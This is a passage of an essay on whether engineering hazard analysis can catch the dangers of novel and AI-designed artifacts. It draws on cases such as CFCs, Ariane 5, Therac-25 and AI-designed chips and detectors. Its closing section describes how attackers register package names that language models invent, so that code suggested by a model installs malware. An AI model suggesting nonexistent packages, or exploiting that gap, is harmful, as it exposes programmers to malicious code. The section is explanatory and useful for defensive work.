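No one can run a fair test now, because the migration has become a cataloged hazard and anyone who analyzes a molten salt reactor can read about it.

Engineers can sometimes protect against a cause they have not identified by preparing for its effects. The regulators asked Terrestrial Energy about several poorly understood processes, including how fission products build up in the salt and how salt vapor deposits in gas lines. The company reasonably replied that the worst results would be leaks, blockages or unwanted changes in reactivity, all of which were already on its list. Boeing's steel battery enclosure worked on the same principle. But this approach helps only if the effect occurs somewhere the engineers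 have prepared for it. The Experiment's designers had prepared for reactivity changes in the reactor but not in a charcoal filter.

The European team's treatment of frozen fuel suggests a better way to handle such cases. An analyst in 1969 could have kept "uranium leaves the tank as a gas" on the list with the cause marked unknown. That entry would have justified measuring the radiation along the gas pipe once a year, at very little cost.

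### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons are a harder case than the uranium migration, whose chemistry was at least partly familiar. They were the first of the family of refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and their inventors were trying to make refrigerators safer. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which were toxic and in some cases flammable. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement that was neither. They tested it on animals, and in 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to a meeting of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle.

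The tests were sound, and the new gas very likely saved lives. It passed because poisoning and fire were the losses people had in mind.

Suppose someone had drawn a master logic diagram in 1930 with "the refrigerant harms someone" at the top. The diagram could have split this into harm inside the house and harm after the gas leaves, which again covers every possibility. Inside the house, the gas could poison, burn or suffocate people, and engineers could check all three. Harm outside the house depends on where the gas goes. It does not burn, dissolve much in rain or react with anything near the ground, so it stays in the air until something breaks it down. A careful analyst could have reasoned this far and recorded that the gas's eventual fate was unknown.

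Going further required a good deal of atmospheric chemistry. High above the ground, ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the gas. Each atom destroys an ozone molecule and, after another reaction, is free to destroy the next, so a single atom can destroy many thousands. Chemists had seen chlorine and light break down ozone in the laboratory by the 1930s, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out what this meant for refrigerants until 1974.

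Even researchers who asked the right question and collected data missed the hazard. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases in the air over the Atlantic and found that it was accumulating. Yet he and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard". These experts had better evidence than any refrigerator designer had in 1930, and published only a year before Molina and Rowland's paper.

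The diagram could thus have revealed a gap in the analyst's knowledge, but not the hazard itself. How useful that is depends on what people do about an entry marked "unknown". Manufacturers could have funded research on the gas much earlier. But if they had refused to sell it until someone could explain what became of it, families would have kept living with sulfur dioxide in their kitchens.

### STPA applied to the air conditioner

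An STPA team examining an air conditioner in the 1930s would have named losses such as injury, damage to the house and a room that stays hot. The team's diagram would have shown a resident and a thermostat controlling a compressor and a fan.

This would have been enough to find the flaw in the single-hose portable model. The thermostat measures only the cool air near the machine, so its reading is wrong for the house as a whole.

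The team would probably have written down the refrigerant leak too, because analysts asking why the compressor might run without cooling the room would soon think of lost refrigerant. They would then have listed the event that damages the ozone layer, but only as a cause of failed cooling. Adding "environmental damage" to the losses would not have changed this, because nobody on the team could have connected the leak to the damage.

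A larger diagram would not have solved the problem either. The team could have included the manufacturer and the government, and asked whether allowing the sale of a million machines could be dangerous. That would have been the right question, but answering it required chemistry that nobody had worked out.

### STPA applied to the fusion generator

An analyst studying the garage fusion generator doesn't strictly have to list misuse as a weapon among the losses, because "people die" covers a bombing as well as an electric shock. The diagram is more likely to cause difficulty than the list of losses.

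An obvious diagram would show the owner, an electronic controller, the fuel supply and the reactor. If the team asks what happens when the controller supplies fuel for too long, they might discover that the generator can explode by accident. But someone who takes the generator apart to make a bomb gives none of the commands in the diagram, because they are building a different machine with a different diagram.

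The team could deal with this by drawing the person who publishes the plans as a controller. Publishing is then a command, and the analysts have to ask when giving it could be dangerous, which the user in Wentworth's story never asked. They would also notice that no one can take the command back. STPA permits such a diagram, and security specialists have adapted the method to deliberate attacks. But analysts using STPA do not have to draw the boundary that widely.

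Nuclear engineers routinely consider weapons, though often in a separate document. Terrestrial Energy excludes malevolent attacks and safeguards from its list of initiating events and covers them elsewhere. Safeguards are measures to keep nuclear material out of weapons, and they exist because people built atomic bombs before they built nuclear power stations. A technology that nobody has yet used as a weapon might not get a separate document on weapons.

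Analysts would also have to determine whether the generator could become a bomb. A gram of the usual fusion fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, can release as much energy as about 80 tonnes of TNT. That justifies an investigation, but the danger depends on how quickly the device can release the energy. To work that out, the analysts would need to understand the new way of producing fusion, and the user asked an AI for the design because people did not know how to build such a generator.

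### Designs that no one can explain

All of these analysts could at least draw the machine. Suppose instead that an AI system produces a device that works, but no person can explain why. A functional FMEA would cover the device's overall purpose and little else. An STPA diagram would show the device as a single box, and a master logic diagram would stop wherever the next cause was inside the device.

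Analysts could still set some limits without knowing how a device works. If they know what a sealed device is made of and can show that it stores no more than 10 megajoules in any form, it cannot explode with more energy than about 2.4 kilograms of TNT, and they could design a wall to contain that. But the calculation covers only energy from the device itself. Like an energy checklist, it would have missed the ozone damage, and it would be little help with anything that can reproduce.

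An obvious reply is to require the designer, human or AI, to supply a model that people can follow, showing what each part does, where energy and materials go, and what each command does. Engineers could check the model against measurements. If it predicts that a part will reach 200 °C and a thermometer shows 300 °C, something is wrong with the model. Analysts could then apply STPA or HAZOP to the model as they would to any other design.

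Yudkowsky's example of thirteenth-century observers suggests that teaching an analyst how a new design works could be more effective than one might expect. A drawing of an air conditioner would not be enough for the observers, but a patient teacher with a pump could show them that air gets hot when squeezed and cools as it expands. People can often learn to follow an explanation they could never have found. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that this works for an air conditioner, but that some designs would take more teaching than anyone could absorb.

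A model simple enough to follow must leave things out, and a hazard can lie in what it omits. Tests may not reveal the omission. A model of the Experiment could have predicted its temperatures and power output correctly throughout its operating life and still been wrong about the salt in storage. Engineers would have to test the model under conditions such as storage, fire and disposal, as well as normal use.

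The requirement would also cover only how the device works, and knowing that did not help people foresee the harm from chlorofluorocarbons. The designer would need to explain how the device affects its surroundings too. An AI that knew more atmospheric chemistry than its users could help a great deal with this, but one that knew only as much as Lovelock did in 1973 would have supplied a clear and honest model that left out the hazard.

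## Whether building from known parts keeps the hazards known

The main reply to premise 3 is that radically novel designs are rarely entirely new. Inventors mostly combine existing parts in new ways, and engineers already have hazard catalogs for many of those parts. If the parts are in the catalogs, most of the new design's hazards should be too.

### Inventions as combinations of older ones

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that all technologies arise as combinations of existing ones. GPS, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks, all of which were already in use for other purposes. The inventors of the jet engine could draw on what engineers knew about compressors and turbines, even though it did not develop from the piston engine through small improvements.

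Arthur also allows for new phenomena. Radar works because metal objects reflect radio waves, an effect nobody had used this way before. Arthur still counts radar as a combination, because engineers needed existing transmitters and receivers to use it.

That is reasonable in a theory of invention, but it hides what matters most for hazards, which is that combining known parts can create a new one. Röntgen discovered X-rays with a glass vacuum tube and a high-voltage coil, both standard laboratory equipment at the time. A hazard catalog for the two parts would have listed cuts and electric shocks but not radiation burns.

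The claim that inventors use known parts is also trivially true if the parts are small enough. Chlorofluorocarbons consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and chemists knew all three elements well by 1928. But chlorine is a poisonous gas on its own and forms table salt with sodium, so a catalog entry for an element is little help in predicting the hazards of its compounds. The reply to premise 3 works only for parts that behave in the new design much as they did in the old ones.

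### Two centuries of US patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how often inventors recombine existing technologies. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing.

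About 77 percent of the patents had at least two codes. Roughly 60 percent introduced a new combination of codes, while the other 40 percent reused an existing one, and this split hardly changed in almost 200 years.

New codes became rare after about 1870. About 150,000 existed by the late nineteenth century, so inventors have added only about 11,000 since, while the United States has granted roughly seven million patents. Even if every new code came from a different patent, well under 1 percent of those patents introduced one. Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky also used the codes and found that original technologies played a very limited role.

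This is strong evidence that inventors seldom start from nothing, but weaker evidence about hazards, because the codes exist to help examiners find similar inventions. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the patent study, mentions the patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The patent had 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class, so by this measure it mostly combined closely related technologies. Yet in 1974 leading biologists had called for a halt to some experiments of this kind, because nobody knew what the altered organisms might do. The disasters they feared did not happen, but no one could have predicted that from the codes.

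### Sudden jumps in performance

Technology sometimes improves in large jumps, though one might expect gradual progress if inventors mostly recombine known parts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. The group found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. A given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year, and the jumps made up about 14 percent of all progress.

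These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps. But technology has far more than 38 trends, and a thousand trends with the same rate would produce about one large jump a year.

Only two of the ten jumps, however, depended on a new phenomenon: nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor that worked at unexpectedly high temperatures. The others included a pyramid, the huge steamship *Great Eastern* and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, made in a modified bomber. These projects applied familiar principles on a larger scale or over a longer distance, and their dangers were mostly familiar too. On the *Great Eastern*'s maiden voyage, for example, a boiler exploded and killed six people.

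Even so, a jump can mislead engineers about what is safe. The George Washington Bridge had a far longer main span than any earlier bridge, and its designers relied on a new theory to make it unusually thin for its length. The bridge was heavy enough to resist the wind. Engineers then used the same theory for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which was much lighter and could not resist the wind.

### Counting the interactions

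A parts catalog lists what each part can do, but many hazards come from interactions between parts. A design with 100 parts has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each pair would need about five months to check them all. Checking the groups of three at the same rate would take more than 13 years.

We also have little reason to expect that the hazards of combining known parts are already documented. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) describes an established view among patent researchers that the benefit of combining two technologies is uncertain until someone tries it. The side effects are presumably no easier to predict.

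Engineers deal with this by keeping most parts from affecting one another. A lamp and a kettle on the same kitchen circuit interact only through the wiring. The wiring supplies a standard voltage, and a circuit breaker cuts the power if they draw too much current, so nobody has to test every lamp with every kettle.

Such interfaces can greatly reduce the number of interactions to check. Suppose the 100 parts form ten modules of ten, and each module affects the others only as a whole. Each module has 45 internal pairs, and there are 45 pairs of modules, so the engineer has 495 pairs to check instead of 4,950. The number of groups of three falls from 161,700 to 1,320.

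This is a good answer as long as the modules are separate. A standard plug controls how electricity passes between two devices, but it does nothing about heat, smoke or vibration. The cells in the 787's battery had defined electrical connections, but thermal runaway still spread from one cell to the next through heat. Engineers therefore have to check the routes that nobody designed, which are usually far fewer than the pairs of parts. A list of energy sources helps engineers work out what heat or gas each module could send to its neighbors.

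A designer who wants the lightest or cheapest machine will also be tempted to remove the separation. For example, one piece of metal can serve as both a wall and a cooling fin. This saves weight, but a crack in the metal then affects the temperature as well.

### Ariane 5

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course less than 40 seconds after liftoff, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a guidance unit that was practically the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software.

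The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. This had caused no trouble on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated an error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

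Ariane 5 did not need the calculation after liftoff. The calculation aligned the guidance unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after liftoff so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

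Programmers have known since the first computers that a number can be too big for its storage, and the engineers had looked for this flaw. They identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that physical limits or wide margins made an overflow impossible. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the unit met its specification without anyone testing it on that path.

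A ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the problem. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board warned of "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated such equipment. It also thought makers of critical equipment should have to state its operating limits, which would have shown that the unit did not suit the new rocket.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people in the 1980s. Its manufacturer, AECL, had earlier helped develop two similar machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, whose computers only added convenience. Both kept the usual hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from coming on when the settings are unsafe. Leveson recounts in *Safeware* that AECL started the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6 package and decided to rely on the computer rather than duplicate all the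 existing interlocks.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. The older Therac-20 had interlocks that limited the consequences.

The older software's operating experience therefore included no serious injuries, but that was the record of the software and the interlocks together. Anyone who consulted it could easily have concluded that the software was safe by itself. Leveson and Turner draw the general lesson that safety is a property of the system in which people use a program, not of the program itself.

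A better catalog could have recorded what protected people from each part, but engineers often don't learn this until they remove the protection. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's review written 30 years later, concludes that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

### Shell Moerdijk

At Moerdijk, the part itself had changed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) describes the test behind Shell's belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. In 1977, Shell heated the two together to 130 °C and saw no reaction. It ran no such test after 1979 and did not re-examine the belief for more than 35 years.

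Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, explains that the new catalyst had more of its active metals in oxidized form than the one Shell had tested. The supplier had not explicitly told Shell about the new formulation. The catalyst still consisted of pellets doing the same job in the same reactor, so it was easy to treat as the same part.

The explosion injured two people and threw debris about 800 meters. According to the Onderzoeksraad, a basic test at the time of the change could have revealed the reaction, and Shell had failed to learn enough from an earlier incident at its plant in Nanhai, China. A Dutch court later fined the company €2.5 million for not doing enough to prevent the accident (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

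Existing science was enough to foresee all of these accidents. Numeric overflows, radiation overdoses and runaway reactions were already on record, and a fairly simple test would have exposed the problem at Moerdijk and on Ariane 5. The cases show that familiar parts can make engineers too confident to run such tests, but not that combinations of familiar parts have hazards people cannot find.

They are also a biased sample, since nobody writes a report when a reused part works well. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some kind of change, but most improvements also follow change, and engineers reuse parts successfully every day.

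### Medical devices that resemble older ones

US law lets many medical devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Most manufacturers do not have to test the device on patients. The agency clears roughly 3,000 devices a year this way.

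A new device can qualify by resembling an older one that qualified the same way, so small differences can add up. If each of 20 successive implants carries a load 5 percent higher than the one before, the last carries more than two and a half times the original load.

Metal-on-metal hips are the best-known failure of this system. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The manufacturer, DePuy, had paired a cup designed for a different hip operation with a conventional stem. In many patients the joint shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when British figures showed that about 13 percent of patients had needed another operation within five years.

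Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. Some were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many of them failed. The relevant experience was on record, as it was at Toulouse and Buncefield, but the procedure required evidence only that the new hip resembled older ones, not of how well the older ones had worked.

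Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen reported in 2011 that 71 percent of the devices recalled for the most serious risks between 2005 and 2009 had 510(k) clearance. This does not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than those that go through the FDA's full review, because 510(k) devices vastly outnumber them.

In a more useful 2023 analysis, Kadakia and colleagues found that devices cleared on the basis of a device with a serious recall were about six times as likely to have a serious recall themselves. This is a problem for the FDA's procedure, but it supports the reply to premise 3. Whether the new devices inherited particular flaws or belonged to riskier kinds, the earlier devices' records would have helped predict the trouble. Engineers can learn a lot about a new design by checking how related designs performed.

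### Whether an AI designer would follow the human pattern

The patent record describes human inventors, and an AI system might invent differently. Some of the pattern would probably hold, because factories work with materials they can buy and machines they already own, so a design full of unfamiliar parts would be slow and expensive to make. This constraint would weaken if AI systems also designed the factories.

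The choice of combinations is more likely to change. With 161,000 patent codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs, and people have tried very few of them. Many would be useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example. But people also leave combinations untried because of their training and the habits of their industries. About half of recent patents with several codes take them all from one class. An AI system equally capable in metallurgy and microbiology is less confined to one field, and engineers from either field might not recognize the hazards of a design that uses both.

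The way people invent has changed before. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) argues that industrial research laboratories changed how Americans invented by bringing skilled people together in teams, which led to an "explosion of novelty". Youn and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Among patents with several codes, the share that stayed within one class fell from about half before 1930 to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War. If a new way of organizing people could change how they invent, a new kind of inventor probably could too. But the share of patents with new combinations stayed near 60 percent throughout, and new codes remained rare.

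An experiment by Arthur and Wolfgang Polak suggests a more serious difference. They gave a computer one simple logic circuit and had it wire copies together at random. Whenever a combination performed a function on a list of useful ones, the computer could use it as a building block. After about 250,000 steps, it had produced an eight-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits did not appear.

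Arthur believes that real technology works in the same way, and that radar could not have come before radio. But people used radio for decades before they built radar, and in that time they learned how transmitters fail and whom they can hurt. Nobody used the simple circuits in the experiment while the computer was building the adder. An AI system could likewise invent a part, use it to invent another, and repeat this a hundred times in simulation before anyone built anything. Each step would combine existing parts, as Arthur says, but the final design could consist of parts that nobody had ever operated.

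This seems to be the best answer to the argument from recombination. Known parts have known hazards because people lived with them for a while, and a fast enough designer could skip that stage. Engineers might still be able to understand the hazards by taking the design apart level by level until they reached parts they knew. But they would have many more interactions to check along the way, and no record of which ones matter.

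### Restricting designs to known parts

People could try to keep the advantages of experience by allowing AI systems to use only cataloged parts, each within the range in which people have tested it. A program could enforce much of this by comparing every part in a design with a list of approved parts and their limits. How well it would work depends on what the list says, as the earlier cases show:

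| Case | Would the rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes, if the list gave the guidance unit's limit on horizontal speed |
| Therac-25 | Only if the list approved the software for use with hardware interlocks and not without them |
| Shell Moerdijk | Only if a change in composition made the catalyst a new part |
| Metal-on-metal hip | Only if the list covered the cup and stem as a combination, or excluded designs that had done badly |
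| Chlorofluorocarbons in 1930 | Yes, because they were new substances |
| Chlorofluorocarbons in 1970 | No, because after 40 years of use they would have been on the list |

The rule would therefore prevent many mistakes with known hazards, but it would not protect against harms that remain undiscovered despite a long record.

A design can operate under untested conditions even when each part stays within its tested range. Suppose each of ten parts spends a tenth of its working life near its upper limit, independently of the others. All ten would be near their limits at once for about a tenth of a second in 30 years. A program searching for the lightest possible machine might produce a design that runs all ten near their limits permanently, because spare capacity adds weight. Engineers would need to set limits on combinations of loads, or test the finished machine at the loads it will carry.

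The amount of performance lost depends on how strict the rule is. Since well over 99 percent of patents after the late nineteenth century introduced no new code, a limit on the kinds of parts might exclude few inventions. A rule that also required familiar combinations would exclude about 60 percent. But these shares count all patents equally, regardless of their worth, and the few inventions that the looser rule excludes could easily include one as important as the transistor.

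A limit on ranges would probably have greater drawbacks. All ten large jumps that Grace describes went beyond what people had built before, and so does any machine that sets a record. Engineers could extend the ranges gradually by testing slightly larger or faster parts, but they would give up some of the speed that makes AI designers attractive.

Limiting designs to cataloged parts would be reasonable for many products. A pump made of standard parts may be a little heavier than the best possible pump, but few buyers would mind. In other cases, the rule would exclude what people want from AI. A new antibiotic is usually a new molecule, so a ban on uncataloged substances would rule it out, although drug regulators already have a way to approve new molecules through trials. A cheap garage fusion generator might be impossible to build from cataloged parts. If it were possible, the generator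 could pass every check on the list even though someone could turn it into a bomb.

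## How novel AI-designed artifacts have been so far

Computers have been designing working hardware since at least the 1990s, so there is now a record to compare with premise 3. For each design, it helps to ask whether people already knew the operating principle and the parts, whether they can explain why the design works, and whether existing checks covered its hazards. The answers are roughly these:

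| Design | Known principle? | Known parts? | Can people explain it? | Did existing checks cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft antenna, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Not every bend | Yes |
| Princeton wireless chips, 2024 | Yes | Known materials in unfamiliar shapes | Mostly not | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Gravitational-wave detectors, 2025 | Yes, but partly untried | Yes | Several of them, after months of work | Only in simulation |
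| Frostbite processor, 2026 | Yes, since 1990 | Mostly | In outline | Only in simulation |
| AI-written software | Yes | Yes, except for packages that do not exist | Usually | Mostly |

### A spacecraft antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. The shape came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, simulates each one and varies the best to produce the next batch. NASA's engineers had already decided to make the antenna from wire, so the program mostly determined how the wire was bent.

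The team used two algorithms, one of which allowed the wire to branch. According to *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, both produced antennas that worked about as well as one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. NASA then changed the mission's requirements during testing. Lohn, Hornby and Linden write in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team adjusted the algorithms, mostly the formulas for scoring designs, and had two new antennas built and tested within a month. NASA approved one of them for flight.

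The antenna was approved without anyone having to explain why the wire bends where it does. Flight tests shake and chill an antenna in much the same way whatever its shape. The shape also has little effect on whether the antenna could hurt someone, because an antenna cannot radiate more power than its transmitter supplies. Suppose the transmitter supplies 2 watts and the antenna is measured to concentrate this tenfold in its strongest direction. A person standing one meter away in that direction would receive about 1.6 watts per square meter, while the usual public limit at these frequencies is 10 watts per square meter.

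### Wireless chips from Princeton

The Princeton chips are much harder to understand. Kaushik Sengupta, whose group reported them in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*). The chips combine standard electronic circuits with antennas, resonators and signal splitters, according to the same article. The AI starts from the required performance and works backward to a layout (Princeton University, *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025). Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code, and the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency (Boing Boing, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*).

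Human designers usually build such a chip from recognizable pieces, each with its own function. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* describes how the AI treated the chip as a single system. An engineer may therefore be unable to say what a particular patch of metal is for. The design also loses some of the separation between modules that normally keeps the number of interactions manageable.

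The laws that govern radio waves in metal have been known since the nineteenth century, and they apply to a chip layout that looks like a QR code as well as to a coil. Engineers can simulate the whole layout, or build it and measure its output. The chip's obvious hazards are overheating, interfering with other radios and exposing people to too much radio energy. The standard tests for these measure the finished device, whatever its layout.

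The lack of an explanation could still cause trouble if the chip went into something like a car's radar. Engineers would know that the radar might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is already on any list of radar failures, but they might find it harder to predict how often this would happen in a hot car or in a chip with a slight manufacturing defect. The kinds of failure in the Boeing 787's batteries were also easier to foresee than the rates.

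Later chip designs follow the same pattern. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes new power amplifiers for car radar frequencies. In August 2026, researchers reported three components for light-based chips, with designs they called "beyond human intuition" (Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*). The components are up to 500 times smaller than conventional ones, but they split wavelengths, sort light and reflect it, which engineers could already do with larger parts.

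### Gravitational-wave detectors

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, by bouncing laser beams along two four-kilometer arms and comparing the arms' lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a program that searched for better arrangements of the same kinds of lasers and mirrors. Ten such elements allow more than 100 million arrangements. The program started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, adjusted up to several hundred parameters at a time, and removed whatever was unnecessary.

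The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 detector designs that were more sensitive in simulation than LIGO's planned successor. The best design for studying colliding neutron stars was about four times as sensitive as that successor on average, which would let it observe nearly 70 times the volume of space.

Rana Adhikari said the first results looked like "alien things", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The researchers took months to work out why one design was so good. The program had added a three-kilometer ring where the light circulates before reaching the detector. This apparently reduced noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

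Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity in exchange for a simpler version of the neutron star design, which means an eighth of the observable volume. A rule that people must be able to understand every AI design could therefore greatly reduce performance, at least for designs like this one.

The search also went wrong in a way that matters for effect-checking. The program scored each design at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, it sometimes produced designs that worked extremely well at those frequencies but not between them. A specification-check at the same frequencies would have passed these designs.

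The other problem was thermal noise from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. The score did not include this noise, and the program's designs included some light paths so short that they made it unacceptable. Krenn and colleagues found this when they calculated the thermal noise of their simplified designs. They raised the minimum path length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and ran the search again.

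Nobody was in danger, but an accidental hazard could arise in the same way. If an optimizer's score leaves out an effect, the optimizer may make that effect much worse for a small gain in something the score includes, even when it uses only known parts. The researchers caught the mistake because thermal noise was already on physicists' list of things that spoil detectors. They had also used that list to guard against some other problems in advance, for example by penalizing designs that would send too much light through a mirror.

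No one has built any of these detectors, but in 2024 a team in China built a smaller experiment, designed by another of Krenn's programs, to link particles of light that had never interacted. Quanta Magazine reports that Krenn was at first convinced the design was wrong. The design used an idea from a neighboring field, and a separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work before the team built it.

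AI systems have also started to help explain designs. University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a language model that gives its designs as readable computer code, so researchers can see the idea and apply it to new problems. This is close to requiring the designer to supply a model people can follow, although quantum optics is unusually easy for this because a few equations predict almost everything.

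LIGO has also used an AI-made controller on the real machine. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory* (2025) reports that the controller reduced control-system noise more than thirtyfold in an important range of frequencies. The researchers produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, so its inner workings may be hard to explain. Engineers can still draw it as one box in an STPA diagram and ask what happens if it pushes too hard, too late or not at all.

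### The Frostbite processor

Most physical designs from 2026 are not very radical. For example, *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes AI agents that turned a published concept for a microwave waveguide into a device ready for manufacture. *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* (University of Vienna, September 2026) likewise describes a search for the best combination of existing components.

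The Frostbite processor is probably among the most novel AI-designed artifacts so far. Architect Labs, a startup, gave its AI agents no design to start from. It chose 25 programs that the chip should run efficiently, let the agents tune their designs on ten of them, and kept the other 15 for a final test. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the agents read research papers, tried out candidates and settled on interaction nets, an idea from 1990. Interaction nets represent a program as a web of nodes, and the computer runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of nodes. The rewrites do not interfere with one another, so the chip can do many at once.

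In the company's simulations, a cluster of four Frostbite tiles was 4.59 times as efficient as a simple conventional core. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten programs that the agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 on the 15 they had not seen. No one has manufactured the chip, and many numbers in the agents' first circuit design were physically impossible.

The design also has idle tiles take work from busy neighbors, and power down if there is none to take. No requirement mentions this feature, so a specification-check could miss it. Powering tiles down could cause errors, because many tiles waking at once draw a surge of current that can briefly lower the voltage. But chip designers have known about such surges for decades, because ordinary processors also switch off idle sections to save power.

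Even a processor with a new architecture has mostly the same hazards as other processors. Like any processor, it could also hurt people by giving the wrong answer if it controlled a machine.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Far more people use AI-written software than AI-designed hardware, so software provides much more evidence. Most of the flaws researchers have reported in AI-written software are of familiar types.

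Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had credited to AI tools. They found vulnerabilities in 861 of them, spanning 77 types in the Common Weakness Enumeration. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) places about 63 percent of the leading types in a group for how programs check and encode input, and about 21 percent in a group that includes the use of risky functions.

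The rates are much higher when researchers choose tasks where mistakes are likely. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models and found flaws in 87 percent of the answers to prompts about integer arithmetic, 67 percent for memory allocation, 56 percent for handling input and 25 percent for cryptography. In a typical case, the program calculates how much memory it needs by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for the variable that stores it, the program reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it. A closely related mistake caused an Ariane 5 rocket to crash in 1996.

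Between these extremes, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45 percent of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites evidence that programmers trust AI-written code too much and skip reviews that could catch the flaws.

AI systems make some familiar mistakes more often than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared large samples of code and found 30,031 cases in which one model's Java programs exposed information through log files, about eight times as many as in the human-written programs. An engineer who knew only how often people make each mistake would check for the wrong things first, but all of these mistakes would already be on the engineer's list of known mistakes.

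These studies are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they seem, because most look for flaws that are already listed. A scanner that reports results by entry number cannot report a flaw that has no entry, so it would find only known types even if half the flaws were new. Some entries are also very broad. "Improper input validation", for example, could describe a large share of programmers' mistakes.

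Scanners are also poor at finding mistakes that depend on what a program is for. Someone has to know, for example, that a hospital's software should not let one patient read another's records. Such mistakes are harder to catch when people cannot follow the code, and Tangermann (2026), in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, reports that some engineers no longer can. These engineers could easily overlook a hazard even if it is an old one.

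### Invented package names

AI-written code has produced at least one hazard that was partly new. Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code written by a language model sometimes calls for a package that does not exist. Trying to install it normally just produces an error, but anyone can register the missing name and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the malicious code.

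The attack works because models tend to invent the same package names repeatedly. An attacker can ask a model thousands of ordinary programming questions, collect the invented names and register the common ones for free. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new user's first upload.

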